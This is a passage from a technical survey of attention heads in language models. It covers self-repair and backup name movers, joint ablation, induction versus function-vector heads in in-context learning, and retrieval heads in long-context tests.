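Flattening the same number of randomly chosen heads did less damage, so the heads selected by their attention matter as a group. The control is imperfect because the selected heads clustered in the shallower layers, while the random ones came from the whole model. The large losses in word prediction also suggest that these heads do more than track grammar, although scores on that test have more room to drop. Attention was not a reliable guide for loosely joined clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", where flattening the best-matching heads did about as much damage as flattening random ones.

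### A sentence about Mary and John

We learn little about any one head from an experiment on more than a hundred. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one behaviour through individual heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They generated many such sentences from templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

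The model reaches the answer in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". These later heads, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When the experimenters disrupted the signal about the repeated name, the name movers attended more to "John". When they instead inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, so that "Mary" was repeated too, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time.

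Wang and colleagues found the name movers by patching each head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names into the direct path to the logits, keeping every other head's output unchanged. The three heads that contributed most to the right answer, in layers 9 and 10, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. In a simulation where each head attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For these three heads, attention weights are a good indicator of what the head adds.

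But two heads in layers 10 and 11 attend to the name in the same way and lower its logit. An attention map does not distinguish them from the name movers, because it does not show whether a head raises or lowers the logit. Wang and colleagues suggest that these negative heads reduce the heavy training penalty for confident mistakes.

### What happens without the name movers

When Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They used mean ablation over sentences with three random names to preserve only the grammar.

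When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads supplying the right name. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". The two negative heads also pushed less strongly against the right name, and one now favoured it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the expected drop in logit difference the backups offset. In their version of the experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Without that rise, all else equal, the drop would have been about 1.39, five times as large.

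When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, not by the 1.11 expected if nothing else changed, presumably because other components adjusted in turn. By this more direct test, the loss would have been 0.85, still three times the loss from simple removal.

The negative heads account for part of the repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced only the input that these heads receive from the name movers. The negative heads normally attend more to the right name than to the wrong one, but after the change this gap in attention fell to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads have already promoted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

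In the four-way scheme introduced at the start, the name movers have high attention and a small lesion effect. The backups are harder to place because their attention varied before any removal. Four of the eight attended to names much as the name movers do, two attended equally to both names, and the other two mainly followed "John". Attention maps would therefore have pointed to about half of them.

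The word "backup" describes these heads' role in this one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the same heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, and that they also do so when given the input that normally reaches the name movers. They probably have this ability all along, and in the Mary and John sentences an earlier head usually moves the name first.

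### Measuring self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* found the same pattern in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The experimenters ablated whole attention layers and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's answer, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change as a result.

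For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer can disrupt others, which should make the total effect at least as large. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. MLP layers process each position separately. Late in the model, they often lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

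Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that the network learns to work without them. But Chinchilla 7B has backups even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would make backups useful, but does not test this.

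When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP in monkeys, a deficit appeared at once and faded over several hundred trials. A transformer's weights are fixed during these tests, and its later layers compensate within the same pass, so there is no early period in which an experimenter could observe the full effect of removing a head. But in a transformer, unlike in a brain, the experimenter can hold later components at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did.

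Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of their models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after a head is ablated, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

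Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, across models of different sizes and families. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and its prediction improved when the head was removed. Some heads with sizeable direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the loss. Researchers therefore can't correct the result of a single-head ablation by multiplying it by a standard factor.

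Rushing and Nanda think ablation may still be able to find the important heads despite this. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they may rank near the top even if ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Heads near the cutoff between important and unimportant are more likely to be misclassified.

### Repair without a replacement

Some self-repair needs no other head at all. Before a model converts its running sum into logits, it applies layer normalisation, which divides the sum by a number *S* proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose output feeds only into this last step, Rushing and Nanda derive

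$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

In the last layer of Pythia-160M, only the final rescaling can respond to a missing attention head, because the MLP layer runs in parallel with the attention layer and does not receive its output. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there, and zeroing one head sometimes raised the correct logit. The results also varied with the method of ablation. Among the tokens where another head in the same layer had its largest direct effect, *S*/*S′* was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation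 and 100% with zero ablation.

It is unclear how much of the repair rescaling explains. Rushing and Nanda report that it offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but in their discussion they give the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair. They recommend treating it as a rough indication.

Erasure is another source of measured self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the missing 0.7 as self-repair, but no other component has replaced the head's contribution. The ablation correctly measures the 0.3 that the head and neuron added together, whereas the direct effect of 1.0 is misleading because it leaves out the neuron's response.

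Rushing and Nanda found neurons in several models that partly compensate when a head is removed. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible changed from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

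If removing a head has little effect, another head may have the same ability, rescaling may have amplified the remaining outputs, or the head may have contributed less than it seemed to. The experimenter has to hold parts of the model fixed to tell these explanations apart.

### Switching on or letting go

Opposition between components seems to be common even when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added to the same direction instead, though they caution that this may be a separate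 effect. GPT-2 shows no such pattern between layers, so this opposition can't explain the backup name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a stronger claim, that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four models whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of removing this signal, they varied it in steps, written as *λ*. At *λ* = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values for a true and a false version of the statement, and at −1 it is fully swapped. They then measured how much each later unit *r* contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

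$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A true backup switch's contribution would stay constant while the signal weakened and then jump. By contrast, a unit with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope *γ* of −1 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is neutral and 1.5 when the signal is swapped. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would conclude that the unit had been recruited, even though it responded to the signal in the same way throughout.

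Of 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings of the signal predicted the settings in between to within about 9% of a unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence that many apparent backups respond gradually. It is weaker support for a general theory, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights were tied to words such as "true" and "false", and studied one kind of verdict at one position. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because swapping a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum the way removing it does.

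*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL after the removal of ten heads that retrieve information. Of the 0.97 logits of total repair, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, and the rest came from weaker copy suppression and from rescaling. In another model, coarsely rounding the weights of such heads also triggered repair, although the heads were still active. This fits a gradual response better than an all-or-nothing one, but the rounding was deliberately severe.

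Removing one head at a time will understate what that head did in the intact model, whether a later head compensates by becoming active or by suppressing less.

### Removing heads together

Suppose a model answers correctly as long as either head A or head B works, and loses 1 point for a wrong answer. Removing either head alone doesn't change the score, so each looks useless when tested separately, but removing both lowers the score by 1 point.

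The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the single losses is called the interaction:

$$I_{AB} = L(A \text{ and } B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

For heads that can replace each other the interaction is positive, and for heads that need each other it is negative.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
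| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value, in the last row, comes from game theory. It is the extra loss a head causes when removed, averaged over every order in which the heads could be removed. If either of two heads, A and B, is enough, removing A first adds 0 to the loss and removing it after B adds 1, so A's value is ½. If the model needs both, removing A first adds 1 and removing it after B adds 0, which again gives ½. The Shapley value detects redundant heads that single removals miss, but the experimenter needs the interaction to tell whether heads replace each other or work together.

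Testing every combination is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible sets. *Neuron Shapley*, a 2020 method by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, averages over many sets. When a researcher already knows the main heads, a method from Gong and colleagues needs less computation. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and rank the remaining heads by how much the effect grows.

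They tested the ranking on the eight known backup name movers, scoring it by the chance that a known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.603, while the new method scored 0.941. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. Rescaling did not produce the result, since the score rose to 0.983 when they held the normalisation fixed.

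Removing the name movers and the known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The table shows this as a positive interaction.

An observational measure, which ranked heads by whether they are active together with the name movers, scored 0.93 at ranking the backups, almost as well as the joint lesions. But when Gong and colleagues removed the top eight heads on that list along with the name movers, the effect was less like that of removing the real backups than when they removed the eight heads chosen by their own method. On the logit difference, it was further off than removing a random eight. Recording the intact model helped narrow the search, but checking the candidates still required a lesion.

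Removing several heads together can also expose gaps in an explanation that otherwise looks complete. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference on the Mary and John task. They then looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect this circuit and the full model differently. Random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced only small differences. A search that added one head at a time found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The full model evidently had ways of finding the right name that the 26 heads did not include.

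The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with repair measured by holding heads fixed, in twelve tests on four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in eleven tests, but the average was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads their method selected explained more of the response to a lesion than adding random heads did. It explained more than adding the next most likely heads of the same kind in only five of the eight.

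## Heads that attend to repeated patterns

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by patching, which measures a head's causal effect, and examined their attention afterwards. Other researchers first look for heads with a recognisable attention pattern, then ask what those heads do in the model.

Each approach has produced an explanation of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its input without any change to its weights. For example, a model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can continue with "Cairo". Researchers attribute this ability either to induction heads, which they identify by where the heads attend, or to function-vector heads, which they identify by the heads' causal effects.

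### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" the first two times. When "Mrs" appears again, an induction head attends to an earlier "Dursley" and raises its logit. This makes the prediction worse because the next word is now "Potter", but most repeated phrases continue as they did before.

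This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies the identity of each token into the next position. The induction head can then use that information to attend to a position that came after "Mrs".

To measure this attention, researchers use text in which repetition is the only pattern. They draw 50 random tokens and repeat the sequence once, so that position 50 + *i* holds the same token as position *i*. The induction score is the average weight a head gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed it the first time:

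$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\; i+1}$$

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports at least one strong induction head in each of eight small models, with a top score of at least 0.87 in each.

The score is purely observational. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads partly by whether they raise the logit of the token they attend to, which the score does not check. One head in the paper's 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for attention but only 0.20 for copying. It also attended to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence.

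The score also does not identify the heads that an induction head depends on. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed heads that carried information about which set of rules a sequence was following. The induction heads then became worse at attending to the right token, and the model's predictions worsened much more than when random heads were zeroed.

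### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Loss is usually lower late in a text because the model has more context to predict from. They subtracted the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th and averaged the result over many texts. A larger value of this token-loss difference means that the extra context improves the model's predictions more.

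They tracked the measure through the training of 34 transformers. In models with at least two layers, it jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training and stayed there. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token on average about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot link two heads in sequence, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

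To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key. This lets a single layer perform the function of both heads. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and in deeper models it came earlier than usual.

They also removed heads from small models. In models with only attention layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The result was less clear in small models that also had MLP layers. They ran no ablations on their large models. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but rated their evidence for large models as correlational. They warned that other mechanisms that link heads across layers might form in the same window.

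Many researchers use the term "in-context learning" for few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new one. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this meaning but preferred the token-loss difference because it was more general, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot ability on average.

### Function-vector heads

Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, found that a model condenses the examples in a few-shot prompt into a vector that represents the task. Adding this function vector to the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, can make the model perform the task without useful examples. A few attention heads produce most of the vector.

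The score for these heads comes from activation patching. Take the task of naming a country's capital:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for the task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that it reads "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The examples no longer show the task clearly.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt and record the probability of "Cairo".
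4. Run it again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and see how much the probability rises.

In symbols, the score of head *a* on a shuffled prompt *p̃* is

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

where *y* is the correct answer and *ā* is the head's average output. If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after patching, the score is 0.06. This is a test of sufficiency.

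### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head in each model for both properties and counted the top 2% on each score as heads of that kind.

In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads. But in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

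Yin and Steinhardt then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts for each and ten solved examples per prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation, starting from the top of either ranking, and removed random heads as a control. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with another head's gave the same pattern of results.

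The damage from removing induction heads was hard to interpret because the induction and function-vector rankings share more heads further down. By the time the experimenters had removed 20% of the heads, many of the "induction heads" they removed also ranked high on the function-vector list.

They therefore repeated the test with a method they call ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When removing function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this excludes about 20 heads from each ablation.

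In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads caused a large drop. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally.

Earlier lesion studies had therefore probably credited induction heads with the effects of heads that do both jobs. One such study, by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, found that removing a small share of the highest-scoring induction heads reduced the benefit of few-shot examples by up to 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

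The function-vector heads left intact may still compensate for the loss of the other induction heads, because their own induction scores are fairly high. Removing both groups together, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers and their backups, would show whether they do.

### The opposite ranking on token loss

The order was reversed on the token-loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In the models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, even with exclusion, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

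Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. A lesion that adds 0.3 at both positions leaves the difference at 0.4, although the model now predicts both tokens less well. A lesion that adds 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th does less damage at each position but cuts the difference to 0.25.

Real lesions follow this pattern. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion experiment in three new models built on a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same reversal. They also plotted the damage at each position in the text with 9% of the heads removed. The damage from removing function-vector heads appeared early and then stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing.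 In their conventionally trained model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more both early and late in the text, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

The token-loss difference also depends heavily on literal copying, because ordinary text is repetitive. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) counted the positions where a model could get the next token right by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens and copying. These positions made up 31.7% of their training text. When they computed the token-loss difference only from positions where copying would not work, the sudden jump early in training disappeared.

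The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Olsson and colleagues showed by lesion that induction heads produce the token-loss difference in small models. Yin and Steinhardt also found by lesion that induction heads matter more to this measure than the other kind of head in all but the smallest models. However, the token-loss difference cannot stand in for few-shot learning. The hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models looks wrong if in-context learning means few-shot learning. If it means the token-loss difference, the question remains open because of the shrinking gap between the two kinds of head.

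Induction heads matter when a task consists of copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could recall a list in order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally moved on to the next item with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Removing a single induction head had little effect.

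Removing only the top induction head sometimes impairs copying in smaller models. *Reading Without a Reader* zeroed this head in its small models and compared the loss of copying ability with the loss from zeroing each of 24 random heads. The top head's effect was clearly larger in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but weak or indistinguishable from chance in the GPT-2 models, despite their high induction scores. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP layer at the same depth did more harm than removing the head.

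A lesion can also impair one behaviour but not another in the same experiment. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), some answers were combinations already shown in the prompt, while others were new combinations that the model had to work out. Silencing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in a Pythia model lowered accuracy on the shown combinations from 0.66 to 0.26 in one comparison and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. Accuracy on the new combinations was already very low and rose slightly, from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11. These heads are necessary for much of the copying, but they have no visible benefit for the new combinations and may interfere with them.

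### What the selection method favours

Function-vector heads had an advantage in the few-shot comparison because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by intervening on few-shot tasks. They chose induction heads using random tokens, which don't resemble those tasks.

The study used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 different ones to measure the damage. But the full list includes translation from English into French, German and Spanish, so a task used for scoring could be closely related to one used to measure damage. Even so, the damage was not guaranteed, because a head that is sufficient to restore an answer may not be necessary for it.

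Excluding induction heads with high function-vector scores from removal adds to the function-vector heads' advantage in the comparison. An induction head that strongly affects few-shot answers will tend to have a high score, so the experimenters tend to leave it in place and remove induction heads that have less effect when patched. The experiment supports the conclusion that attending in the induction pattern does not by itself make a head important for few-shot learning, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim that no induction head is important.

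A causal score also depends on the tasks used to compute it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is off by one, so that a model has to infer the extra step of adding 1. It used patching to find the heads responsible and found that each supplied a different part of the "+1". None were among the model's function-vector heads, so the standard function-vector score would have missed them, even though it is based on an intervention.

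A fairer comparison would use interventions to score both kinds of head on copying and on few-shot tasks. It would then remove the top heads from each list and measure both behaviours.

### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until training ended. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared.

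Many heads that became function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that these heads might do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention has become more varied. They found this less convincing, because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores still matter a great deal to few-shot accuracy. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so not every function-vector head needs to start as an induction head.

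These observations come from watching training, so a proper test has to change the training itself. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors at every position where copying would have given the right token. The repetitions were still in the model's input, but learning to copy them did not lower the training loss.

At the end of training, the accuracy of the model trained against copying was 66% lower than a normally trained model's at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and that head developed gradually. In a control model, the same number of positions were ignored, but they were chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the normal model,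 compared with 13.3% for the model trained against copying.

Many of the remaining high scores were misleading because the heads lowered the logit of the token they attended to. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores did this in the model trained against copying, as did two of the top ten in the normal model. The negative heads in the Mary and John task behave similarly.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer instead of picking one out of the question, such as naming a capital or forming a past tense. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the model trained against copying and 20.6% for the normal one. The gap was often much larger on tasks that require copying. For example, the normal model picked the first item from a list of five 95.6% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the other model.

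Copying can help a model even on tasks that seem to need a new answer. In sentiment classification, the right label usually appears among the solved examples. The normal model scored 64.6% on this task and the model trained against copying scored 17.4%. When the experimenters removed every example with the correct label, the normal model fell to 2.7% and the other rose to 36.8%. Across all 34 tasks, the model trained against copying scored 22.1% on this version of the test and the normal model scored 15.1%. That lead shouldn't count as better learning, because examples that show only wrong labels will mislead any model that tends to copy. But these results do mean that average few-shot accuracy mixes copying with other abilities, so a lesion that affects only one of them may barely change the average.

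Function-vector heads still formed in the model trained against copying, and they still mattered to its few-shot answers. Few-shot learning of this kind therefore does not require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. A weaker version of the developmental idea is still possible, since some induction remained and could have served as a starting point. The evidence also comes from fairly small models with low accuracy on many tasks, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

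### Training for stronger induction patterns

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short snippets for practising induction. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. The snippets were frequent at the start of training and faded out by the end. The researchers trained comparison models on ordinary text alone, using the same amount of computation.

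At the two smaller sizes, models trained with snippets developed induction heads in earlier layers, but this did not make them consistently better at few-shot tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text alone did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

The researchers then zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each layer and measured few-shot accuracy on those 19 tasks. As a control, they zeroed one random head per layer. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of each model's original score.

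| Model size and training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion, ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion, with snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion, with snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion, ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion, with snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads did more damage to the model trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training a model to show a mechanism does not make the model depend on it. They suggest that the snippets created several redundant induction heads, so losing some of them mattered less.

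The table supports this less firmly than it first appears. Relative to the random control, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with snippets lost 14.1 points, compared with 10.4 for the one trained on ordinary text. The widest gap is in the smallest models, where removing random heads raised accuracy by 17% in one case, so chance variation must be large. At 1 billion parameters, the snippets had not strengthened the induction pattern, since the model trained on ordinary text had more heads with a positive induction score.

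Removing one head from every layer also removes many heads that are not induction heads. In the smallest model trained on ordinary text, only 3 of the 12 removed heads had a positive induction score. The experimenters also did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so some of the damage may come from losing those.

Kapl and colleagues also found evidence that the strength of an attention pattern does not determine how much a model relies on it. One of their models applies the same block of layers twice to each input. Its strongest induction heads ended training with scores close to those in the conventional model, but removing many of its induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference more than it did in the conventional model. They trained only one model of each type, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

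## Heads that retrieve facts from long texts

Induction heads matter most when the task is copying. Finding a fact in a long document and repeating it is a copying task, so an attention-based score has a good chance of identifying the heads a model needs for it. One such score predicted the effects of lesions well on the test it was designed for, but much less well when the question and the relevant sentence had no words in common.

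### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text, the haystack, and then asks the model a question about the needle. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity San Francisco has to offer.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to find the heads responsible. They chose needles that the model could not already know, so a correct answer had to come from the text. As the model wrote its answer, they checked every head at every token. A head got credit for a token if its highest attention weight was on a token inside the needle and that token was also the one the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle for which it got credit:

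$$S_{\text{ret}} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* is the set of tokens credited to the head. A head credited with nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9.

The score therefore depends on the model's output as well as the head's attention. A head that always attends to the word before the one the model is producing scores zero, even if all its attention is on the needle. Like choice probability in the monkey experiments, the score does not show that a head contributes to the behaviour. A head that attends to the right word and lowers that word's logit, as the negative heads in the Mary and John task do, would score as high as one that raises it.

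The score also counts only the highest weight, so a head that gives 0.5 to an attention sink and 0.4 to the right word scores nothing for that word.

Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Between 45% and 73% of the heads scored exactly zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling a head a retrieval head. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on longer texts, 12 heads were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain parts of a needle, such as the sandwich or the park.

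### Masking the retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then masked heads in order of their scores and tested the models on new needles. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered performance on the needle test to below 50 out of 100 in every model. Masking random heads lowered it much less.

The answers got worse in stages. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads masked, it made up a fluent answer, such as going to the beach. The weaker heads could evidently still supply parts of the needle without the strongest ones.

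Models also made up answers when no heads were masked, and in those cases their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token. This fits the lesion results, but it does not show that the inactive heads caused the errors. An earlier part of the model may have failed to detect the needle, leaving the heads with nothing to retrieve.

Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on more realistic tasks. They had GPT-4 write questions about news articles too recent to be in Mistral's training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in two comparisons, while masking other heads at random had no significant effect.

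They also tested the model on academic knowledge, school mathematics and questions that combine several facts. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model had to answer directly, but it clearly reduced performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first. In those cases, the model often missed facts stated in the question.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the direct answers came from knowledge stored in the model. That could be true for questions about academic knowledge, but the numbers in a mathematics problem appear only in the question. A model that answers such problems without written steps probably gets most of them wrong even without a lesion, so a lesion could lower its accuracy only slightly. Written steps also repeat names and numbers from the question, which is the kind of copying the retrieval score selects for.

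### Other tasks and newer models

A list of retrieval heads made for one task may not suit another. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned two models on three long-text tasks and scored every head on each task. They compared the lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no head has a nonzero score in both.

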